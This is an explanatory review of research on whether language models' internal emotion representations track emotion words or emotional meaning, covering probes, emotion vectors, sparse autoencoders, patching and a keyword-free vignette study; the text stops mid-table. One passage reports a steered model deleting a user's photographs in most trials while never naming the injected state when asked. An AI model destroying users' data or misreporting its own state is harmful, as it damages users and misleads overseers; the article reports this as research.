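# Do language models' emotion representations track emotion words or emotional meaning?

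## The question and the methods used to test it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. From these, researchers can identify many properties of the passage, such as the tense of a verb, the rough location of a city, or an emotion. An emotion representation is a pattern of activations that researchers can use to tell grief from anger, or an emotional passage from a neutral one. It is much less clear whether such patterns track emotion words or emotional meaning.

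*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "I am furious". When a detector built on a model's activations fires on it, the model may have detected anger or just the word "furious". *Whether, Not Which* (2026), an earlier paper by the same clinical psychologist, opens with a scene that names no emotion: "A kitchen table set for two, as usual." One plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a man's photograph and a small urn sit across from the woman's seat. A human reader still recognises grief at once.

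If one detector fires on both texts, it cannot be detecting emotion words alone. But it may have learned only which words tend to appear in writing about grief. Such a detector would also fire on the kitchen table text, because "urn" often appears in writing about death and mourning.

None of the experiments on this problem gives direct evidence about whether a model feels anything. Keeman makes no claim about experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that the researchers at Anthropic who found representations of 171 emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make no such claim either.

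### Three accounts

Language models' emotion representations could track keywords, meaning, or something in between. Discussions of the problem usually consider only the first two.

On the emotion-word account, the representation responds to words that name emotions, such as "furious" or "grief". On the associated-vocabulary account, it responds to a wider set of words that name no emotion but often occur near one, such as "urn", "eviction" or "betrayed". On the contextual-meaning account, it responds to what a text conveys through the way its words combine, beyond what the same words would convey as an unordered list. The accounts make different predictions about three changes to a text:

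| Account | Emotion words removed, situation kept | Word order scrambled | Words kept, meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | Signal disappears | Signal stays | Signal stays the same |
| Associated vocabulary | Signal mostly stays | Signal stays | Signal stays the same |
| Contextual meaning | Signal mostly stays | Signal weakens or disappears | Signal changes with the meaning |

Removing the emotion words tests only the emotion-word account. If the signal survives, that account is false for that signal, but the result doesn't favor contextual meaning over associated vocabulary, because both predict it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes this point about stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion, since they still contain the vocabulary that goes with it. Keeman's vignettes also contain associated vocabulary, such as "withdrawal" in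 the scenes of financial betrayal and "died" in the scenes of medical failure.

Scrambling the word order helps separate the effect of emotion words from that of emotional meaning, though less cleanly than the table suggests. A scrambled passage is unlike almost anything in a model's training data, so a weaker signal might reflect the unusual input rather than the loss of meaning. A person who read the kitchen-table text as a shuffled list would also probably still guess that someone had died, so by the definition above, the list still conveys some of the text's meaning.

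The most informative tests keep the words the same but change the meaning. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses control pairs such as "The dog bit the mailman" and "The mailman bit the dog". An emotional equivalent would be "I was furious, not sad" and "I was sad, not furious", which contain the same five words but report different emotions. A similar test changes the story by changing a single number, such as whether an ambulance arrives after 4 minutes or 40. A representation that tracks only words should give nearly the same reading for both versions.

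A representation might respond to all three in some proportion. The experiments should then measure how large each share is, which is harder than showing that one of them is not zero.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's starting vector, a list of numbers, in an embedding table. This vector is the same in every sentence, so the word "urn" starts with the same numbers in a story about mourning as in a catalogue of coffee equipment.

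These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest model in Keeman's study has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google that Hollowell (2026) examines in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, has 46 layers and vectors of 4,608 numbers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, every layer reads the running vector at each token position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, write the update as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

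$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is its value after the layer's attention output is added. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (a small network inside the layer) works on each position separately. The vector for "urn" can therefore come to reflect the untouched plate and the photograph only through attention, so contextual meaning has to build up in the layers. Any information a decoder can get from the embedding table does not depend on context.

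The label "layer 0" has different meanings in different papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. Barenholtz uses it for the token embeddings before any attention, while Hollowell (2026), *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, uses it for the residual stream after the first layer has run.

### Probes, emotion vectors and scores

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. It multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the sum into a prediction:

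$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Researchers fit the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ on texts with known labels, without changing the language model, and then test the probe on other texts. The function $g$ converts raw scores into probabilities. A binary probe might separate emotional from neutral texts, and an eight-class probe might predict which of eight emotions a text conveys.

An emotion vector needs no such fitting. One takes the average activation over texts that convey an emotion and subtracts an average over other texts:

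$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$$

Hollowell uses a method that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method uses 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. It averages the residual stream in each story over all token positions from the 50th onward, where the emotional content should be present. Averaging over the stories for one emotion gives $\bar{h}_e$, and averaging over all 171 emotions gives $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$. Subtracting $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$ from $\bar{h}_e$ gives the emotion vector $v_e$. (Leaving emotion $e$ out of the reference mean would only lengthen this vector by a factor of 171/170.) The last step removes from every emotion vector the directions along which activations vary most on neutral dialogues, using enough directions to cover half of that variation. A new text's score for an emotion is the dot product of its activation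 with $v_e$.

A low overlap between two emotion vectors can be partly due to the choice of reference texts. If the reference is other emotional text, the subtraction cancels much of what emotions have in common, but if it is neutral text, the common part remains. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg built a pain direction both ways. According to Barenholtz, its cosine with their fear direction (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.12 when the reference included sentences about fear and 0.58 when it was neutral.

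Studies often report the success of a probe or an emotion vector as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three grief texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three neutral texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The grief text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if the 0.4 rose to 0.61, the AUROC would reach 1.0, even though the lowest grief score would be only 0.01 above the highest neutral score.

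### Static word vectors as a comparison

A decoder that uses only static word vectors can test how much can be decoded from vocabulary alone. GloVe, a widely used set of these vectors, assigns 300 numbers to each of 400,000 words based on which words occur together in 6 billion tokens of encyclopedia and news text. Each word has one vector for all its uses, so, as Barenholtz notes, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

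Averaging the vectors of a text's words gives a single vector for the whole text but discards word order. "The dog bit the mailman" and "the mailman bit the dog" have the same average. *Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) explains what this means for a set of 120 Arabic sentences, each of which has a partner with the same three words in a different order and a different label. A method that sums or averages word vectors cannot label more than 50% of these sentences correctly, however good the vectors are.

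Barenholtz reruns published decoding studies, including one on emotions, with averaged word vectors in place of model activations. If word vectors do as well as the model, the decoding result is no evidence for contextual meaning. If the model does better, the advantage might come from contextual meaning or from richer word associations, since a language model learns from far more text and can distinguish between senses of a word like "sharp". Static vectors therefore give only a lower bound on what word associations can achieve, and the upper bound is unknown.

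### What successful decoding leaves open

The concern that probes might detect only words predates research on emotion vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe had found linguistic structure in a model or had simply learned the task on its own. They tested part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

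A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could have achieved most of its accuracy on the real task by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. They also found that probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher tagging accuracy than probes on its second, but lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Emotion probes that score highly on early layers may also be relying on word identity.

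*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because in them "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to test for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, so one of the controls gave all activations at the same position the same random label.

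Control tasks do not rule out the associated-vocabulary account, however. They test whether a probe could have memorised arbitrary labels, but the association between "urn" and mourning is not arbitrary, so a highly selective probe may be detecting that association.

A probe can also find information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences 78–83% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer, and did about as well as on models with ordinary training data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. In another comparison, starting from random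 vectors instead cut the probes' accuracy from 75–84% to 60–63%. These were small, pre-transformer models, but newer models also fail to use information that a probe can find. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had just given a wrong one.

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires changing its activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a source text, such as one about rage, and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token position. The researcher then runs the model on a target text about grief, replaces the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and lets the run continue. If the model's answer moves towards rage, the copied activations carried information that later layers use. Steering is a simpler intervention that adds a multiple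 of an emotion vector to the residual stream. Researchers can also delete a direction from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes, although Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Tests of whether a model uses an emotion representation also need to specify what it uses it for, because a representation can affect a model's choices while rarely affecting its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a pain direction to the residual stream of several open models. A linear probe distinguished the resulting state from one produced by a sadness direction with 98–100% accuracy. When Ferrara asked the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, what had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials. But when given a choice between deleting a user's photographs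 and turning on a desk lamp, the same model deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16–29% under sadness.

None of these interventions can distinguish between the three accounts by itself. If patching from "I am furious" pushes an answer towards anger, the patch may have carried a representation of anger or a trace of the word "furious", and the model would be using it in either case. Whichever method researchers use, they need well-chosen texts to separate the accounts.

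### What "pre-verbal" can mean

A language model's response to a text can be called pre-verbal in the modest sense that the model detects emotion before naming or categorising it, but not in the literal sense, because its only input is words. Keeman uses the term "affect reception" for detecting that a text is emotionally significant, as distinct from identifying which emotion it conveys. The distinction comes from human neuroscience, where a fast pathway is thought to register that something matters (in about 12 milliseconds) before a slower one identifies what it is (in about 40). The analogy is structural, and Keeman does not suggest that language models have anything like an amygdala.

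In a transformer, "before" means at an earlier layer. Detection comes first if a probe can separate emotional from neutral texts at an early layer, while a probe for specific emotions performs best only at a later one. This ordering would be weak evidence for two separate mechanisms, since telling two classes apart is easier than telling eight apart, and the two-class probe might peak earlier for that reason alone. Categorising and naming may also happen at different layers. Hollowell looks for naming directly by projecting each emotion vector onto the model's output vocabulary and recording the layer at which the emotion's own word ranks high.

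Early detection is also compatible with the associated-vocabulary account. If the embedding of "urn" already encodes its association with mourning, a probe can detect that association at the first layer it examines, before the model has identified the person in the photograph.

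## How emotion representations were found, and where the keyword objection arose

The search for emotions inside language models began in 2017, when Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for specific emotions in much larger models and examined at which layers the information appears, which components carry it, and whether the model uses it. Keeman's keyword objection is mainly to the texts used in these studies.

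### Mid-layer attention

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied ten open models from five families, ranging from about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their texts came from crowd-enVENT, a dataset of 6,800 short descriptions in which crowdworkers recalled an event that had made them feel a given emotion. Each description has one of 13 labels, including "neutral". The crowdworkers also rated the events on what psychologists call appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was and who was responsible for it.

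The prompt gave two worked examples, "My first child was born" (joy) and "My dog died last week" (sadness), and then asked for the emotion in a new text. Human readers recover the writer's own label only about half the time, and the models did so roughly 40% of the time or more. Tak and colleagues analysed only the texts that each model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. This makes sense for studying a working mechanism, but it favours texts whose emotion is easy to read, and texts that name their emotion are probably among the easiest.

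In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the accuracy of a linear probe at the last token rose until about layer 10 and then levelled off. Accuracy also levelled off around mid-depth in the other nine models. A probe with one hidden layer did considerably better than the linear probe in the early layers, so those layers already contain information about the emotion in a form that a linear probe misses.

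In patching experiments, Tak and colleagues copied last-token activations from a text with one emotion into a text with another, over five neighbouring layers at a time. Copying attention outputs transferred the emotion only in the middle of the network, around layers 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B. Copying MLP outputs worked in slightly later layers. Setting these outputs to zero reduced performance most in the same region. When the prompt asked for the text's first word instead of its emotion, the final layers mattered most, so the mid-layer result is not just a product of the prompt's format.

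Tak and colleagues also recorded which tokens the last position attended to most. The early layers of Llama 3.2 1B attended mainly to syntax, and layer 9 was the first to attend to emotionally important words in the text. They hypothesize that attention in a few middle layers gathers emotional information from the text and brings it to the last position, where the MLPs process it.

These results are good evidence that the models use the information, but an attention head that only copied words like "furious" or "died" to the last position would produce all of them.

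The appraisal experiments are harder to explain with emotion words alone. Tak and colleagues trained probes to predict the writers' ratings, then used the probe weights as steering directions. Adding the direction for other-agency (the sense that someone else caused the event) at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made the model answer "guilt" more often. A list of emotion words wouldn't obviously capture who was to blame. Associated vocabulary might, however, since people describing guilt probably write "I" where people describing anger write "he" or "my boss". Tak and colleagues also caution that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in these models.

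### Sparse autoencoders and late emotion features

*From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) locates the emotion representations later in the network. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that people can interpret. This helps because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things.

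A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, without changing the model. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the quantity

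$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \beta\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in $z$. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each activation with only a few non-zero entries. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction in the residual stream. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, Shu and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. People or language models write a short description of what a feature represents after looking at the texts that activate it most. The description is a hypothesis, and a feature described as "anger" might only detect angry words.

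Shu and colleagues ran three models on 9,870 texts from four datasets, including crowd-enVENT, in which people had reported their own emotions. Each prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", and they measured features at the last token. They kept the most active features for each emotion, grouped the features' descriptions into 82 topics, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the topics into syntax, concepts and emotion. In all three models, syntax features became active first, followed by features for concepts such as events and roles, and then emotion features.

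They conclude that Tak and colleagues' mid-layer probes were probably detecting "emotion-correlated semantic concepts" rather than emotion itself. This matters for the keyword objection because a sadness probe that relies on features for funerals and hospitals would be close to what the associated-vocabulary account predicts, although those features may themselves depend on context.

It is less clear that the late features represent the emotion in the text. The "emotion" category included "explicit emotion-related terms" as well as affective language, so a feature for the word "furious" and a feature for anger would both have been counted in it. At the last token, the model is also about to answer with an emotion word, so some of the late features may help prepare that answer.

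To see which features the models use, Shu and colleagues set features to zero and measured how the score for the correct emotion changed. In Gemma 2 2B they found 105 influential features, of which 28 came from the two earlier phases and were mostly about syntax. No feature had a description matching disgust, and the model seemed to combine features for negative sentiment and emotional turmoil to represent it.

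Shu and colleagues then learned a multiplier for each influential feature and used the multipliers to improve the models' answers. Over seven models, this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.60 to 0.70. To check whether the improvement depended on word shortcuts, they removed every text containing a word or word pair highly correlated with a label, which left 1,332 texts, and applied the same multipliers. The average rose from 0.54 to 0.65, so the improvement was just as large.

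This filter is stricter than a ban on emotion words, since it would also remove "funeral" if that word strongly predicted sadness. But it keeps words weakly associated with an emotion, and those associations can add up over a whole text. Filtering also tests only whether the improvement survives, so the features could still respond to vocabulary that passed the filter.

### Emotion neurons and a shared emotion space

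In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied single neurons in the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write short dialogues between two characters on 5,040 topics, ten per topic for each of six emotions. Filtering left 293,715 dialogues.

For each neuron $u$ and emotion $e$, Lee and colleagues calculated $P_{u,e}$, the share of tokens in that emotion's dialogues on which the neuron was active. They rescaled the six shares so that they sum to 1, and computed the entropy of the result:

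$$\hat{P}_{u,e} = \frac{P_{u,e}}{\sum_{e'}P_{u,e'}}, \qquad H_u = -\sum_e \hat{P}_{u,e}\log\hat{P}_{u,e}$$

The emotion neurons were the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, meaning those whose activity was most concentrated in one emotion. In the 8B model, 1,882 of them responded to anger and 1,070 to surprise, and the counts for the other emotions were in between.

This measure favours neurons that detect particular words. A detector for "furious" might be active on one token in every thousand in the angry dialogues and never in the others. Its entropy would be 0, the lowest possible value, so it would be on the list. A neuron that tracks the mood of the whole conversation might be active on 60% of the tokens in angry dialogues and 30% of the tokens in the rest. Its entropy would be about 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.79, so it almost certainly wouldn't be on the list.

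The effect of silencing the emotion neurons varied by emotion and model. In the 8B model, silencing the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.1% to 37.2%, but silencing the happiness neurons changed almost nothing, and silencing the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, the disgust neurons didn't matter, but silencing the surprise neurons cut accuracy on surprise from 93.2% to 73.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons can take over when some are missing. Alternatively, many of the listed neurons may never have contributed much to the answer.

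Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found emotion information spread widely over neurons and layers, which fits the weaker of Lee and colleagues' results. They studied Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, using a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences, each rewritten several times to convey different emotions. They averaged the activations over all tokens in a sentence, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these averages varied most. Since emotion was the main systematic difference between the sentences, the leading directions should represent emotion. This gave a space of 50 dimensions, compared with thousands in the original activations.

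They then compared this space with eight datasets of human writing, including GoEmotions (English Reddit comments labeled by emotion), tweets, news headlines, German plays and Hindi short stories. The average direction for an emotion in the human texts was close to its direction in the synthetic ones, with mean cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94 depending on the model and language group. Linear probes in the shared space averaged 39–47% accuracy. Reichman and colleagues call this strong performance, but how far it exceeds guessing depends on how many emotions each dataset distinguishes.

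The match was about as good for the non-English datasets as for the English ones, so it cannot depend on particular English words. It could still depend on emotion words in general, because a multilingual model may represent "furious" and its Hindi translation similarly.

Averaging over tokens also gives vocabulary a direct route into the results. In the residual stream, each layer adds to what is already there. For a text of $T$ tokens with starting vectors $x_t$, the average after layer $\ell$ is therefore

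$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{\ell,t}$$

where $\Delta_{\ell,t}$ is everything the layers have added at position $t$. The first term on the right is the average of the text's token embeddings, which ignores context and word order entirely. Rewriting a neutral sentence as an angry one will usually bring in angrier words, and those words shift this term whatever the layers do. The layers may add contextual meaning in the second term, but nothing in the comparison separates the two.

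### Did every earlier study use emotion words?

Keeman claims that every existing study in this literature used texts in which explicit emotion words signalled the emotion, as in "I was devastated" and "she was furious". In such texts the word and the emotion always occur together, so no amount of this data can show whether a probe has found the word or the emotion.

The claim fits Lee and colleagues' work well. They describe their dialogues as "containing explicit emotion expressions", and they asked the model that wrote the dialogues to "vividly convey" a named emotion.

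The keyword objection fits Tak and colleagues' study less well. They quote two examples from crowd-enVENT: "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", which its writer labelled as pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife", labelled as fear. Neither names an emotion. Some texts in the dataset do, since Keeman took 80 keyword-rich texts from it. Tak and colleagues don't say whether they masked emotion words in the texts they used, so we don't know how many of those texts named an emotion.

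Shu and colleagues' data also include both texts that name the emotion and texts that don't. Among the texts that most strongly activated one group of disgust features, they list "Seeing someone spit on the floor in the street" and "Feeling disgust toward brutal violence and physical aggression". Only the second names the emotion. One of their four datasets, EXPRESS, masks the emotion label in its texts.

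The clearest counterexample is *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025), which Keeman cites. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write their scenarios and prohibited it from using words like "happy" and "sad".

| Study | Texts | Do the texts name emotions? | Whose emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Recalled events from crowd-enVENT | Unknown share; quoted examples do not | The text's |
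| Lee and colleagues | Synthetic dialogues | Yes | The text's |
| Reichman and colleagues | Rewritten sentences and eight human datasets | Not controlled | The text's |
| Shu and colleagues | Recalled events and other self-reports | Some do | The text's |
| Wang and colleagues | Synthetic scenarios | No | The model's reply |

So Keeman's claim is false as stated. It is more defensible to say that Tak, Lee, Reichman and their colleagues did not compare how a model processes emotional texts with and without emotion words. The keyword-free examples in crowd-enVENT also do not resolve the broader objection about vocabulary. For example, "A housemate came at me with a knife" names no emotion, but "knife" alone would be a reasonable clue to fear.

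### The emotion a model is asked to express

Wang and colleagues avoided emotion words in their scenarios, but they studied how a model represents the emotion in its own reply, rather than the emotion in the user's text. These two representations could be quite different. If a user writes that they have lost their job, the text conveys something like sadness or fear, but a model told to sound happy has to express happiness in its reply. Wang and colleagues criticise Tak, Lee and their colleagues for studying only the recognition of emotion in text.

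Their dataset has 160 everyday scenarios, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, which makes 480 texts. They ran Llama 3.2 3B on each text six times, instructing it to express a different emotion each time. GPT-4o-mini classified 98.85% of the replies as expressing the requested emotion, and they checked its classifications by hand. They took the activations at the last token of the input and subtracted the average over the six runs. They then averaged what was left for each emotion to get a direction.

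All six runs used the same text, so the subtraction removes what the text contributes to all of them, including any emotion it conveys. This is the purpose of the design, so we cannot use these directions to learn how the model represents the emotion in the text.

The instruction may also have reintroduced emotion words. In the lay summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?* for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang and colleagues argue that, because the input texts contained no emotion words, any differences in activations must come from the emotion mechanism itself. But the instruction also differed between runs. They could separate the six emotions perfectly at layer 0, when the model had barely begun to process the text. Since the texts were identical across runs, that separation must have come from the instruction. If the instruction named the emotion, the directions at that layer may reflect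 little more than its name.

Wang and colleagues then removed the instruction and added the directions to the later layers (11–20) while the model replied to new scenarios. The replies expressed the intended emotion 91.22% of the time. When they instead adjusted the specific neurons and attention heads that they had found to drive each emotion, the figure rose to 99.65%. These results show that the directions control the emotional tone of a reply, but the experiments did not test whether the model uses the same directions when it reads an emotional text.

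### Who first raised the objection

Keeman traces the objection to Lee and colleagues, and says their discussion acknowledged that emotion neurons might fire on "cohyponyms or syntactic frames". Cohyponyms are words in the same category, such as "grief" and "rage", which both name emotions. A syntactic frame is a sentence pattern such as "I was so ...". The attribution looks like a mistake. Lee and colleagues' paper has no discussion section, and neither its conclusion nor its limitations mention the problem. The two limitations it lists are that it covers only six emotions and only text.

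Wang and colleagues prohibited emotion words in their scenarios so that differences would come from "event semantics rather than lexical emotion cues", but they did not test what happens without this precaution. Keeman raised the keyword problem as an explicit objection to the earlier findings and tested it on the emotions that models read in text, by comparing keyword-rich texts with clinical vignettes that name no emotion.

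## The first keyword-free test: 96 short vignettes

Keeman wrote 96 short vignettes that never name an emotion, and ran them through six open models alongside 80 texts that do.

### The texts

The vignettes cover the eight primary emotions in Plutchik's scheme, each at its strongest: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. Each emotion has three topics, with four vignettes per topic. The grief topics are bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Without this variety, a probe that had learned to recognise death could be mistaken for one that detects grief. Keeman's rules prohibited emotion words, phrases that express sentiment, and descriptions of anyone's inner state. In one of the rage vignettes, papers lie scattered across a conference table after a falsified report is discovered.

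Another 96 texts on the same topics have no emotional content and serve as the neutral comparison. They are flatter and more procedural than the vignettes. The 80 keyword-rich texts, ten per emotion, come from crowd-enVENT, the collection that Tak and colleagues used.

Keeman checked the vignettes for leftover keywords using lists of about 20–25 words for each of six emotions, plus about 35 positive and 35 negative words. A vignette passed if it contained no emotion word and at most one positive or negative word. The kitchen-table scene passed because its only match was "cold", which describes the coffee. Keeman reports that the "overwhelming majority" of the vignettes had no emotion-word matches but gives no exact count. The lists had no category for admiration or vigilance, so the check was weaker for those two.

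The method comes from clinical psychology, where researchers use written scenes to evoke emotions in people. In one validated set, readers picked the intended emotion more than 80% of the time. No independent readers rated Keeman's vignettes, a limitation Keeman acknowledges, so the labels reflect what one clinician meant each text to convey.

### The prompt, the models and the probes

Keeman put each text into the prompt that Tak and colleagues had used, after its two worked examples. He then read the activations at the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to name an emotion.

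The models were Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B from Meta and Gemma 2 9B from Google DeepMind. Keeman tested a base version of each, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. He ran all the experiments on a laptop.

Keeman trained linear probes on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer. The probes were evaluated with five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the texts and testing on the remaining fifth, then repeating with a different fifth until every text had been tested once.

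### Emotional or neutral?

A probe separated the vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly in all six models, with an AUROC between 0.999 and 1.000. The score reached its ceiling early, from 9% of the way through the network in Llama 8B Instruct (layer 3 of 32) to 38% in the Llama 1B base model (layer 6 of 16).

Keeman did not expect such a high score and ran two further checks, both only on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

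The first tested whether the probe was detecting vivid writing. Keeman wrote 24 detailed neutral narratives about subjects such as calibrating a spectrometer, making watches, tidal flats and a morning market. They matched the emotional vignettes in sensory detail and sentence structure, and averaged 104.5 words to the vignettes' 115.8. Keeman left out human stakes, relationships, moral weight, urgency and physical danger. The probe, which had trained on all 192 vignettes and neutral texts, then estimated the probability that each narrative was emotional.

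At layer 10, the probe classed none of the 24 neutral vignettes as emotional. The mean probability it gave them of being emotional was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. A description of a salt flat scored highest, at 0.34. The six vignettes about natural environments averaged 0.113, while those about routine processes averaged 0.003. Keeman suggests that descriptions of landscapes share more words with emotional writing.

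The scores were higher at earlier layers. The mean was 0.32 at "layer 0", where some narratives scored above 0.5, and had fallen below 0.17 by layer 7. Keeman takes layer 0 to be the token embeddings and argues that the probe there works from vocabulary alone, while later layers resolve the ambiguity. But the activations come from the final colon, which has the same embedding in every prompt, so at least one layer of attention must already have run for the scores to differ between narratives.

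The second check removed the two worked examples, in case the words "joy" and "sadness" in the prompt were helping. The AUROC for separating emotional from neutral vignettes stayed at 1.000, and the score for telling the eight emotions apart went from 0.934 to 0.938. So the result doesn't depend on the examples, at least in this model.

### Which emotion?

Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without emotion words. On the keyword-rich texts, the probes were almost perfect in every model. On the vignettes, the AUROC fell to between 0.933 and 0.989. For eight emotions the AUROC averages over comparisons between emotions, so guessing still gives 0.5. (The 12.5% chance level that Keeman quotes alongside these scores applies to accuracy.)

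| Model | Emotional vs neutral reaches ceiling | Eight emotions, keyword-rich | Eight emotions, vignettes | Trained on keyword-rich, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on keyword-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B Instruct | Layer 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B base | Layer 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Layer 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
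| Llama 8B base | Layer 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B Instruct | Layer 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B base | Layer 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

The drop was about 5–7 points in the 1B models but only 1–2 points in the larger ones. It was statistically significant in 12 of 18 comparisons (six models, three kinds of activation each). The base models did slightly better on the vignettes than their instruct versions, so the ability to classify them does not come from instruction training.

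The last two columns show what happened when Keeman trained a probe on one set of texts and tested it on the other. A probe that had learned nothing but emotion words would be guessing on the vignettes. The keyword-trained probes instead scored between 0.809 and 0.943, so whatever they had learned from texts like "I was devastated" also helped with texts that name no emotion. (Elsewhere in the paper, Keeman gives slightly lower figures for Llama 8B, 0.904 and 0.917.)

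In every model, probes trained on the vignettes transferred better to the keyword-rich texts than the reverse. The gap was about 11 points in the 1B models and 1.5–3.5 points in the larger ones. Keeman attributes it to probes trained on keyword-rich texts relying partly on the keywords, while those trained on the vignettes have to rely on a more general signal. The vignette probes were also trained on more texts, 96 compared with 80.

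In the keyword-rich texts, the emotion was easiest to read from attention outputs 43–75% of the way through the layers and from MLP outputs 43–97% of the way through. Keeman therefore suggests that Tak and colleagues' mid-layer result may mostly reflect attention.

### Removing layers

In the knockout experiments, Keeman zeroed the attention or MLP output of one layer and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. Removing the attention output at layer 9 of Llama 1B Instruct cut accuracy by 52.5% on the keyword-rich texts and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Tak and colleagues' patching experiments had pointed to the same part of this model.

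Keeman calls a layer critical if removing its output cuts accuracy by more than 20%. The small models had many more critical layers for the vignettes than for the keyword-rich texts:

| Model | Attention: keyword-rich | Attention: vignettes | MLP: keyword-rich | MLP: vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
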